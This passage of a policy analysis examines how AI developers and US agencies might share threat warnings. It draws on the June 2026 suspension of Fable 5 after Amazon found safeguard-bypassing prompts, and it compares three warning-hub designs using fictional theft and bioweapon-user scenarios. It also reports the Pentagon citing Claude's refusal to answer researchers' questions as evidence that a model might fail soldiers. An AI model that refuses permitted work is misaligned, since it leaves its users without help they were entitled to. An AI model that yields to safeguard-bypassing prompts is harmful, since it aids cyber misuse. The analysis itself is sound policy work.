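To include that danger in the five-firm model, suppose each report carries a one-in-ten chance of a penalty of 60 for the sender. This adds 6 to the expected cost of sharing, raising it from 3 to 9. Each firm would then lose by sharing, even if all the others shared too.

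### Amazon's warning and the June suspension

Anthropic released Fable 5 on 9 June 2026 with safeguards to stop it from helping with cyber attacks. It gave the less restricted Mythos 5 to a small group of trusted partners. Amazon's researchers soon found prompts that got around some of Fable's safeguards, and Amazon told Anthropic. On 11 June Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, mentioned the finding to White House officials on a call about something else. They encouraged him to tell Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent, which he did that day. At least five other companies also called officials, according to Axios' *How Amazon and the White House ended Anthropic's Fable* (2026).

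An Anthropic source told Axios that the government called at 1 p.m. the next day and gave the company 90 minutes to take both models down. At 5.21 p.m. Anthropic received an export control order that barred all foreign nationals, including its own employees, from using them. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality, so it switched the models off for everyone.

Officials described the order as a last resort after hours of talks. A way around Mythos's safeguards worried them more because they considered the model more capable than any other on the market. In *How a warning from Amazon led the White House to shut down*, Nolan (2026) relays White House adviser David Sacks's account that a trusted partner of both sides had found the weakness, and that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. A source familiar with the government's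 thinking told Axios that Anthropic had shown a "lack of seriousness".

In its *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026), Anthropic complains that the directive gave no details of the security concern. The company had heard only spoken evidence of a technique that essentially involved asking the model to read some code and fix its flaws. Anthropic accepts that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but wants a transparent legal process for doing so.

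According to Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026), Amazon's report contained one demonstration of how to exploit a flaw, and every other model Anthropic later tested could reproduce it, including the much weaker Claude Haiku 4.5. These are Anthropic's own tests, but an outside specialist, Katie Moussouris, read Amazon's report and told Axios that the government's response seemed out of proportion to it.

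The public evidence therefore favours Anthropic on the technical question, but officials may have had other reasons. Nolan cites a Semafor report that the government suspected a Chinese-linked group had already used the technique. The basis for that suspicion is unclear, and Anthropic said the White House never raised Chinese access with it. If officials did have evidence of the group's use, they withheld the most useful part of the warning from the company best placed to check it. Anthropic was keeping Fable customers' data for 30 days and had released the model only three days earlier, so it could probably have searched for the group's activity as far back as the release.

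The episode may make companies more careful about what they tell officials. Ben Murphy of the Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank, warned that developers could become less open with the government. An engineer at Amazon, which had invested at least $13 billion in Anthropic, told Herrera and Nolan that colleagues were joking that their company had "snitched". The next company to find a weakness in a partner's model might tell only the partner. A less scrupulous company might exaggerate a weakness in a rival's product to get it withdrawn.

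But government pressure also led Anthropic to promise to share more. The company trained a new filter that blocks the technique in over 99 percent of cases, and the government lifted the controls on 30 June. Sobhan (2026), in *US lifts restrictions on Anthropic's advanced AI models*, reports that Anthropic had agreed to report any malicious activity to the government, which can reimpose the controls if the company breaks its commitments. Anthropic also promised to tell officials about significant jailbreaks and patterns of misuse, and to show them its threat reports before publication.

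Anthropic has kept sharing information since then. It published its long misuse report in September and told the government about its model's visa applications. But a company that reports under threat may send only what its lawyers think it must. An early warning often starts as a guess about odd accounts, and lawyers may advise against sending guesses.

### Punishing a supplier

The Pentagon wanted to use Claude for all lawful purposes, but Anthropic refused to allow mass domestic surveillance or fully autonomous weapons. On 3 March 2026 the Defense Secretary, Pete Hegseth, formally designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk under two laws, which let the Pentagon keep the company's products out of military contracts. No American business had received that designation before, according to Herrera and Nolan.

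The Pentagon argued that Claude might fail soldiers. If a model refused to cooperate during a battle, people could die. As evidence, the Pentagon cited Claude's refusal to answer researchers' questions at one agency and Anthropic's statement that a possible operation would break its terms of use, according to a summary by the law firm Steptoe, *D.C. Circuit Clarifies Scope Of Department Of War’s Exclusion Authority Under FASCSA* (2026).

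In August a judge in California ruled that one of the Pentagon's two supply chain risk designations of Anthropic was "unlawful retaliation" (Kelley, 2026, *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was 'illegal and baseless'*), but in September a federal appeals court in Washington upheld the other by two votes to one. Mondaq's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Exclusion Of Anthropic From DOW Supply Chain Under FASCSA* (2026) explains that the law behind the first designation concerns sabotage by an "adversary", while the law behind the second covers "any person", so the Pentagon didn't need to show that Anthropic was hostile. The majority also found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic refused a contract term, not because of the company's public campaigning on AI safety.

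Anthropic has asked all the appeals court's judges to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling leaves companies open to punishment for refusing the Pentagon's demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). Seventeen former national security officials support Anthropic and accuse the Pentagon of deciding first and finding its reasons afterwards (MeriTalk, *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement*). The government opposed a rehearing on 18 November, saying that the case raises no legal questions of broad importance (Foretek, 2026, *Feds Urge DC Circ. To Deny Anthropic Risk Suit Rehearing Bid*). Morse (2026), in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, expects the court to grant the rehearing.

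Some of the evidence against Anthropic came from its ordinary dealings with agencies, although the case wasn't about threat warnings. A developer that frankly tells the Pentagon how its model fails under attack could reasonably worry that its words will end up in a court file.

In June, the White House memorandum NSPM-11 extended the risk to other national security agencies and to subcontracts by ordering an end to contracts with companies that repeatedly act against its policies. The government says the order is meant to protect troops who depend on AI systems. Breaking Defense interpreted it as aimed at Anthropic, with an exception that would let the NSA keep using Mythos.

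If an agency makes an exception for sharing threat intelligence, its head must personally report it in writing to two of the President's assistants within 30 days. Because exceptions expire within a year, an agency that wants warnings from a developer the White House dislikes would have to keep defending the relationship. The clause applies to contracts, so an agency might avoid needing an exception by exchanging warnings without a contract.

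Companies also have to consider the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection and competition law. In September 2026 an official confirmed to Reuters that the FTC was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other developers. The FTC's chairman also helps lead the Super Intelligence Force, so a developer could be reporting incidents to a group that includes the head of an agency investigating it. The FTC can't reasonably promise to ignore evidence that a company has harmed its customers.

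AI companies are similarly reluctant to give the EU's AI Office access to their models because it is a regulator, according to *Gatekeeping the Frontier*, an analysis by the British defence research institute RUSI. Rules that separate warnings from enforcement could help, as they do in the electricity industry.

### Could a warning channel become surveillance?

People tell chatbots about their illnesses, legal troubles and political opinions. The civil-liberties objection is that a permanent channel between developers and intelligence agencies could gradually give the government access to those conversations. At first, developers might report only users who seemed to be making a biological weapon. If the reports proved useful, officials might ask about drug dealing next, and then about plans for a protest. Each request might look like a small extension of the last, but developers would be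 voluntarily giving the government information it might otherwise need a warrant to get.

Anthropic's agreement to report "any malicious activity" is broad enough to cover both a state-sponsored hacker and a teenager asking how to get into his school's network. Most alarms about rare dangers are false, so many of the people reported would be innocent. Even if the developer later cleared someone, the report might stay in government files.

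The Electronic Privacy Information Center (EPIC), an American campaign group, doubts that the current rules offer enough protection. EPIC's *White House Publishes National Security Presidential Memorandum, Removing Guardrails on AI* (2026) notes that NSPM-11 replaced a Biden-era policy whose accompanying framework banned some uses of AI and required extra scrutiny of others. The new memorandum has no such framework, and it refers to the privacy of "American citizens", although constitutional protections also cover many non-citizens. EPIC was writing about agencies' use of AI rather than threat warnings, but some of the same agencies would probably help to run a warning channel.

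NSPM-11 forbids national security agencies to use AI for "unauthorized or unlawful surveillance" and makes their heads responsible for compliance. This is only partly reassuring, because Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon was over uses that might have been lawful.

Supporters of a channel propose more specific safeguards. Hersman wants her proposed centre to have strong civil-liberties protections, and says companies' reports to agencies should be "appropriately sanitized". A developer could remove users' names and describe only the behaviour. Anthropic's June commitments likewise refer to patterns of misuse, not named users. The police could seek a warrant if they needed to identify somebody.

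These safeguards would work well against distillation or a hacking campaign, because other companies can often act on a description of the accounts' behaviour. They would work less well against one person planning a biological attack, because the police would need to know who that person was. The legal exception for emergencies may not cover a danger that is serious but not yet immediate, so using the channel for such cases would mean losing either some privacy or some warning time.

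The objection is weaker when warnings go from agencies to companies. An agency can tell a developer to replace its engineers' passwords without revealing anything about the developer's users. A channel could start with such warnings while Congress and the courts work out what companies may send back.

Developers also have a commercial reason to limit what they share. Users who think the government is reading their conversations may switch to a model they can run on their own computers. No developer could then spot the few users who were dangerous.

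### Leaks and suspected insiders

Jassy gave officials Amazon's warning on a Thursday, and by Saturday Axios had reported the company's role. Amazon said it didn't disclose the details of such talks with governments, so it presumably hadn't wanted the publicity. A company considering a confidential report could reasonably conclude that its name might be in the news within two days.

The risk of a leak grows with the number of people who know about a warning. If each person had, for illustration, a 2 percent chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 10 percent with five people and about 55 percent with forty. An agency therefore has a good reason to tell fewer people than could usefully act on the warning.

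A leak is most damaging when the suspect works for the company. If the FBI suspects one of forty storage engineers but doesn't know which, a notice to all forty would reach the thief. He could then delete the evidence, copy the files sooner than he had planned or leave the country. Even if the investigation is discreet, the suspect may notice it before he is arrested. The FBI arrested the OpenAI engineer about nine days after staff found the hidden recorder, and he could have noticed in the meantime that it was gone.

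The agency can tell one or two senior people outside the suspect's team, such as the head of security and the company's top lawyer. It needs more than one contact in case the first is the suspect or a friend of the suspect. The company can then treat the whole team alike, as in the Larkfield example, though experienced engineers may guess what is happening.

The company also has to be fair to an employee who may be innocent. If an agency says an engineer has suspicious foreign contacts, his employer may dismiss him on evidence that neither of them can see. The contacts may turn out to be his relatives. If the agency corrects its mistake a month later, it can't easily get him his job back. Colleagues from the same country may wonder whether the company suspects them too. They may be less willing to report their own mistakes, such as clicking on a fraudulent link, and the company could lose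 some of its earliest signs of an intrusion.

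## Which design would suit AI developers and operators?

The best design would link a small team with security clearances to a much wider unclassified network. The team could read secret reports about thieves and weapons, which an industry-run exchange couldn't do. The network could reach the cloud companies and water utilities that have no cleared staff, most of which a wholly classified centre couldn't reach. But Congress would probably have to change the law before such a centre could deal properly with users suspected of biological misuse, and no American agency is an obvious host.

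### What people have proposed

The most detailed plan for a secret channel is the AI Threat Fusion Center proposed by Hersman, a former director of the Pentagon's Defense Threat Reduction Agency. In her article for War on the Rocks, a national security website, government analysts and cleared company staff would study the same threats and test models on classified computers. She would start with biology, because other bodies already share information about cyber threats. Companies would share suspicious patterns of use, high-risk prompts and evidence of foreign targeting, but not identifiable user logs. They would also help govern the centre and could lend it staff.

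Hersman takes NCTC as her legal model, but her centre would not collect foreign intelligence or do police work. She also points to a legal risk separate from privacy and antitrust. If a developer finds that its model can explain a step in making a weapon, export control laws may forbid it to share the finding, and the penalties can be criminal, so the developer is safer saying nothing. Hersman wants a safe harbour, a rule protecting companies that share in good faith, and accepts that Congress may have to create it. She leaves the choice of host agency for later.

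Rosen and Covino, writing for the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, want ODNI to become the "federal fusion point" for information about AI risks. CAISI would supply what it learns from companies and outside testers, and ODNI would pass the results to CISA, other agencies and industry. Rosen and Covino also propose a separate exchange in which the major model and cloud providers would detect and disrupt AI agents that attack computers.

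CSET would build on existing bodies. CISA's Joint Cyber Defense Collaborative could share more intelligence with frontier developers, and the Frontier Model Forum could act as the agencies' point of contact for its members. CSET argues that companies need secret information to assess their own models as well as to protect them. For example, the Department of Energy already tests Anthropic's models for nuclear risks.

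RAND's *Governance Approaches to Securing Frontier AI* (Mitch, Malone and colleagues, 2025) compares three schemes for enforcing security standards with a fourth option, self-regulation with closer government help. It rates the fourth option low on the security it would achieve, but ranks it joint best with industry certification for limiting the burden on companies. Under this option, a single federal agency would deal with developers, because interviewees found the number of agency contacts confusing. Developers would get their own ISAC only if they clearly wanted one, and it could begin as a group inside the existing ISAC for information technology.

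Mitch and colleagues also outline how agencies might share a warning. Intelligence agencies write a tearline about fraudulent emails aimed at AI developers, and the lead agency sends it to the developers' security teams. The teams report what they find, even if they find nothing, because the agencies can use an empty result to see where the attackers haven't been. The lead agency removes the companies' names and returns the combined results to the intelligence agencies, which then send more detail to the developers that found signs of the attack.

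The Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, is more worried that companies will stop cooperating. Its report *Prepared, Not Paralyzed* (Egan, Michaels and Withers, 2025) recommends that sharing stay voluntary but that the White House science office plan how to make it compulsory. It also calls for including AI companies in the government's planned AI-ISAC and for creating a permanent group of agencies modelled on the Cyber Response Group, which meets between crises as well as during them.

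An older proposal, *Coordinated Disclosure of Dual-Use Capabilities* (O'Brien, Ee et al., 2024), deals with what a model can do rather than who is attacking. It divides the work among "finders", a "coordinator" and "defenders". In its hypothetical example, a developer discovers partway through training that its model can break into critical infrastructure on its own. The developer tells the coordinator, which alerts CISA. Agencies and the developer then use the model to find and fix flaws before a hostile state builds a similar model. GOLD EAGLE, the Treasury-led clearinghouse, now does part of this for software flaws.

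### Three designs

These proposals reduce to three designs. In a classified centre, cleared staff from about six frontier developers work beside intelligence analysts. In an industry exchange, the members run the organisation and government agencies join as members. In a hub, a small cleared cell reads the secret reports, and an unclassified desk sends instructions to companies and collects their replies.

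The two designs overlap. Hersman's centre would also issue tearlines, because she doesn't think it realistic to share classified information widely inside AI companies. But it would work mainly in a secure room, whereas the hub would focus on sending usable instructions to people outside one.

| | Classified centre | Industry exchange | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Host | An intelligence agency | A non-profit run by its members | An agency for the cell; a non-profit for the desk |
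| Members | Frontier developers and agencies | Any developer, cloud provider or deployer that joins, plus agencies | Named contacts at developers and cloud providers; ISACs for everyone else |
| Clearance | Everyone in the room | Nobody | The cell, and two or three people at each developer |
| Direction of flow | Both ways, among a few | Mainly between companies | Both ways, with an answer to every report |
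| Separation from enforcement | Needs a legal rule | Strong, unless a regulator joins | Needs a rule for the cell; the desk is outside government |
| Legal protection | Export control safe harbour, antitrust protection | The 2015 Act, while it lasts | The 2015 Act, plus new law for biological cases |
| Cost | High, for secure rooms and classified computers | Low, from members' fees | Moderate |
| Speed | Fast to a few people, slow beyond them | Fast for what companies see, slow for secrets | Fairly fast to everyone who must act |

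Most of the hub's cost would be staff. A week has 168 hours, so filling one position day and night takes at least four people working 40 hours each, or about five allowing for holidays and illness. Two positions in the cleared cell and one at the unclassified desk would need 15 people. At an assumed $250,000 each, including overheads, they would cost $3.75 million a year, before rent and computers.

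Hiring the analysts would be harder than funding their posts. Egan and colleagues found that the best-paid job in NIST's 2025 budget for AI evaluation paid $164,000, while a similar role at OpenAI paid $200,000 to $370,000 plus shares. Companies could lend staff, as Hersman suggests, but analysts on loan shouldn't handle reports about their employers' rivals.

#### Finding a host

CAISI has the technical knowledge and already works with developers, but it is poorly equipped to run a warning service. Associated Press' *Staff at U.S. Center for AI Safety Are Reporting* (2026) describes a body with $10 million a year, no permanent leader and a new name, CAISSI. It has also stopped publishing its research. Egan and colleagues wanted to give it $59.2 million a year, and Rosen and Covino at least $84 million. Two former officials told the Associated Press that its staff had recently been asked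 to report informally to a White House office. After the government suspended Anthropic's models in June, a developer might hesitate to send early suspicions to CAISI.

The NSA can release its own reports without asking another agency, but an AI company's foreign customers may dislike it working closely with an electronic spying service. CISA knows the operators best, but it doesn't gather intelligence itself, and the White House left it off the AI task force. ODNI can settle disputes over what to release, though it has recently lost staff and closed its cyber centre.

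ODNI is probably still the least bad host for the cleared cell, with officers on loan from the NSA, FBI and CAISI. Congress would need to fund the posts by law so that the cell didn't close when agencies recalled their officers. The unclassified desk could sit in the information technology ISAC, where companies already know how to share warnings.

### An imminent theft of weights

Larkfield, the fictional developer from the earlier example, keeps a backup of its Osprey model with Tamar, a fictional cloud provider. At 9 a.m. on Tuesday, the NSA learns that a foreign spy agency controls a maintenance account and will use it to copy the weights at 11 p.m. on Wednesday. The report names Larkfield and describes the account but doesn't identify the cloud provider it belongs to.

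In the classified centre, Larkfield's liaison officer reads the report at 11 a.m. and recognises the account as Tamar's, which might have taken an outsider hours. But she can't close the account herself, and Tamar has no representative there. The NSA approves a tearline at 3 p.m., and the FBI reaches the right manager at Tamar at 8 p.m.

Nobody at the industry exchange can read the report. The NSA takes the full 24 hours allowed for an urgent tearline, and officials spend another three hours reviewing it. At noon on Wednesday the exchange tells every member to replace the passwords of maintenance accounts that can reach stored models. Tamar replaces its passwords in time, but five other cloud companies that had no problem also replace theirs, and several hundred people now know that something is wrong.

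In the hub, the cell and the NSA agree on the wording of an instruction by 3 p.m. on Tuesday. The desk looks up which cloud providers hold Larkfield's weights and telephones Larkfield and Tamar by 4 p.m. It warns other providers on Thursday, after the danger to Osprey has passed.

| | Classified centre | Industry exchange | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| What Larkfield learns | Nearly everything, but only one person, Tuesday 11 a.m. | A general instruction, Wednesday noon | That its backup is at risk and what to do, Tuesday 4 p.m. |
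| When Tamar learns | Tuesday 8 p.m. | Wednesday noon | Tuesday 4 p.m. |
| Time left for Tamar to act | 27 hours | 11 hours | 31 hours |
| Likeliest failure | The company that must act isn't a member | The tearline comes too late or says too little | The list of contacts is out of date |

The hours are assumptions, but they show how much the outcome depends on the time available. If the NSA had learned of the plan a day later, Tamar would have had three hours to respond under the classified centre and seven under the hub. The exchange's notice would have arrived 13 hours after the theft began.

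The exchange works much better if Tamar notices the intruder first. The exchange could then send every other cloud provider a description of the log-in within an hour or so, without waiting for the NSA. The hub's desk could do the same, but a classified centre would add little until its analysts connected the log-in to a secret report.

The hub's contact list would be valuable to a thief because it would show who stores whose models, so the desk should record only the names and phone numbers of security staff, not where the weights are stored.

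### A suspicious user who changes companies

In the second case, which begins without a secret report, a user spends three weeks asking Larkfield's model how to grow a dangerous pathogen. He mentions no target or date. On day 1, a Monday, a Larkfield employee reads the conversations and closes the user's account. On day 2, the user opens an account with a rival, Quillon, and asks about a later stage of the work. On day 4, he rents computers from Tamar to run a biological design tool that anyone can download.

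The classified centre is best at judging how serious the case is. Larkfield sends a description without the user's name, and by day 3 government scientists recognise the order of his questions from an earlier attempt that remains secret. But Quillon's filters don't flag him until day 9. Even then, the centre can only guess that the two reports concern the same man, because neither contains his name.

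The centre's rules could also limit the warnings it shares. Hersman wants to prevent the use of shared data for "punitive regulatory or law enforcement action". Developers need that reassurance for themselves, but if the rule also covered their users, the centre couldn't tell the police about a dangerous user. The rule should protect only the company that makes the report. A centre with NCTC's exact mandate might also have to leave out a user with no foreign connections.

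The industry exchange is better at tracking him. On day 1 Larkfield submits coded versions of his telephone number and payment card, which other members can compare with their own records. The exchange has to mix a secret key into the code, because otherwise a computer could try every telephone number until one matched. Quillon recognises him on day 2 and Tamar on day 4, and both close his accounts. The law generally allows this, though the companies' promises to customers may not.

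But nobody in the exchange knows whether he is a terrorist or a student writing an ambitious essay. The companies have no clear emergency to report, so they don't call the police. He downloads the design tool and continues working on his own computer, where none of them can see him.

A hub could do both jobs if it kept them separate. The desk, outside government, would match the accounts. The cell's scientists would receive only the descriptions, from Larkfield on day 2 and Quillon on day 3. If they said on day 4 that the questions looked serious, Larkfield could decide that this was an emergency and give the user's name to the FBI. The FBI could then ask a judge for warrants covering the other accounts.

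| | Classified centre | Industry exchange | Hub |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quillon learns he is a banned user | Not for certain | Day 2 | Day 2 |
| Tamar learns | Never | Day 4 | Day 4 |
| Government scientists give their opinion | Day 3 | Never | Day 4 |
| Police learn | If the centre's rules allow it | If one company decides alone to call | Day 4, if Larkfield decides it is an emergency |
| Likeliest failure | Nobody connects the accounts | Nobody can judge the danger | The law forbids Larkfield to ask for advice |

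That last failure is likely under present law. A description of a user's request may count as the contents of the user's messages, because the legal definition of contents includes substance and meaning. Larkfield may therefore be able to consult the scientists only in an emergency, even though it needs their help to determine whether there is one. Congress could solve this with a narrow exception that let a developer describe a case to a few government scientists without identifying the user.

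Matching accounts also spreads mistakes. If Larkfield misjudged a vaccine researcher, she could lose access to three companies' services in four days without knowing why. The desk should accept an entry only after an employee has read the conversations, delete it after perhaps 90 days unless somebody confirms it, and give the account holder a way to appeal. It must also let each company decide what to search for, so that a court doesn't treat the company as an agent of the government.

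### Who should belong?

OpenAI's *Democratic governance of frontier AI, part II* distinguishes between frontier developers, inference providers (which host and run models), deployers and users. A warning network could use similar groups, because each controls a different part of the system. Sorting members by size alone would be a mistake, because a company with 30 employees may hold a model that a foreign spy agency badly wants.

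Small developers can't spare an employee to work in a secure room, so a classified centre would mostly serve their largest competitors. To take part in a hub, a small developer would need only two people who answer the phone and can lock its storage. Small developers should be exempt from the rule that only contributors receive warnings, at least for theft and biological threats.

Foreign developers are harder to include. An American centre can't readily clear a French company's engineers, but it can send a tearline to the French government and ask it to deliver the warning. Hersman thinks a fully joint international centre would take too long to negotiate, and prefers to link national bodies, starting with CAISI and Britain's AI Security Institute. The Hoover Institution (2024) published a more ambitious argument for an allied system of AI threat assessment and defence, based partly on the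 fact that the talent, chips and cloud services behind frontier models come from many countries. Links between governments would pass on warnings more slowly than one shared centre, but they could start now.

American agencies wouldn't send Chinese developers intelligence about Chinese hackers, but they might want to warn one that a terrorist was using its model. That warning would have to go between governments, through the AI incident channel announced in September.

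Some developers publish their models' weights for anyone to download. They can't recall the copies, so they can do little about a misuse warning that arrives after release. The best time to warn them is before they publish. After release, a warning is more useful to companies that host the model, which can close a suspect's account, and to DNA synthesis companies, which can check the suspect's orders. O'Brien and colleagues include both among their defenders. Their second hypothetical example concerns an open-source biological design tool that becomes much better at designing pathogens. Nobody can withdraw the tool, but a warning gives governments time to prepare countermeasures.

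Cloud providers need to be full members, as Tamar's case shows. But Amazon, Google and Microsoft also develop AI models. Their security staff should receive warnings only about systems they host, and shouldn't pass those warnings to colleagues who sell or build models. Developers would have to trust the providers to follow these rules, because they couldn't easily check.

Operators without cleared staff will always outnumber those with them. The Center for Cybersecurity Policy notes that the executive order behind GOLD EAGLE emphasises rural hospitals, community banks and local utilities. Clearing someone at each one would be impractical, and often useless, because a small hospital may have nobody who can change its software. The hub should send instructions through the operator's ISAC and also to the supplier that maintains the operator's equipment. The Alliance for Critical Infrastructure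 could help reach large operators because, according to Business News This Week, it already has a two-way channel with the ISACs.

### Objections to building anything new

Many people prefer to fix existing bodies before adding another. Mitch and colleagues recommend looking at current platforms first, and warn that government has set up many platforms that industry barely used. They cite a 2019 survey of security staff in which only 17 percent named ISACs or similar organisations as their main source of threat information.

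This objection is right about most of the hub. The ISACs can distribute warnings, GOLD EAGLE can handle software flaws, and the NSA's AI Security Center can help developers resist theft, so the hub need not duplicate them. Hersman replies that existing bodies lack the legal authority, secure computers and highly cleared staff to handle the most secret material. Her reply is strongest for biology, where no routine channel exists. The new part could therefore be just the cleared cell and a way of matching banned accounts.

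Officials could test the objection cheaply by sending practice warnings through the current bodies to every frontier developer and its cloud providers over six months. If nearly all the warnings reached somebody able to act within a few hours, the case for a new cell to deal with theft would be weak.

Others doubt that companies will keep sharing voluntarily. Egan and colleagues suggest that the government could compel them to share under the Defense Production Act, a Korean War law that lets the President demand information from industry for national defence, although Congress had let the law lapse when they wrote. Compulsion would suit a few definite events, such as the theft of weights, but would work badly for vague suspicions. O'Brien and colleagues warn that companies unsure what they must report may send too much to avoid blame and overwhelm the coordinator.

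A hub would also have to treat competing companies fairly. It should simultaneously warn every company that faces the same danger, and publish its rules for choosing contacts even if the warnings stay secret.

Finally, anyone who broke into the hub might learn about the weaknesses of a whole industry, which is a good reason for it to store little information. The cell can leave the original reports on the intelligence agencies' systems, and the desk can delete company reports once it has acted on them. A break-in at a classified centre that tested models and stored the results would expose far more.

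### How to tell whether it works

The most useful measure would be the number of hours from when an agency collects information to when it reaches someone with the power to act. In the hub's version of the theft, this took seven hours, with two spent getting the report to the cell, four agreeing the wording and one reaching the companies. Recording each stage separately would show whether to press the NSA for faster decisions or update the telephone list. The hub should report its slowest cases as well as the typical one, because a company could lose its model through a single late warning.

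A fast warning is useless if all its recipients ignore it, so the hub also needs to know what they did in response. Each measure below could mislead officials who relied on it alone.

| Measure | What to record | How it could mislead |
|---|---|---|
| Delivery time | Hours from collection to a person who can act | Staff may rush out vague warnings |
| Share acted on | Warnings that led to a check or a change | Staff may send only easy warnings |
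| Share confirmed | Warnings after which the recipient found the threat | A good warning may arrive before there is anything to find |
| Answers to companies | Company reports that received a useful reply | Staff may count a polite acknowledgement |
| Wrongly matched users | Accounts restored after an appeal | Some people won't know they can appeal |
| Missed warnings | Attacks that an agency knew about but didn't pass on | Reviewers see only the attacks that came to light |

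Counting missed warnings is the best check on the other measures, because a hub could otherwise score perfectly by sending one safe warning a year. After every serious theft or attack, an inspector with access to secret files should find out whether any agency had information that could have helped the victim.

A hub will send too few warnings to measure precisely how often companies act on them. If it sent 12 in its first year and companies acted on nine, the observed rate would be 75 percent, but the underlying rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 43 to 95 percent. Practice warnings would provide much more data. If 75 out of 100 unannounced test calls reached somebody who could lock the storage, the plausible range would narrow to about 65 to 83 percent, and the hub would know which 25 telephone numbers to fix.
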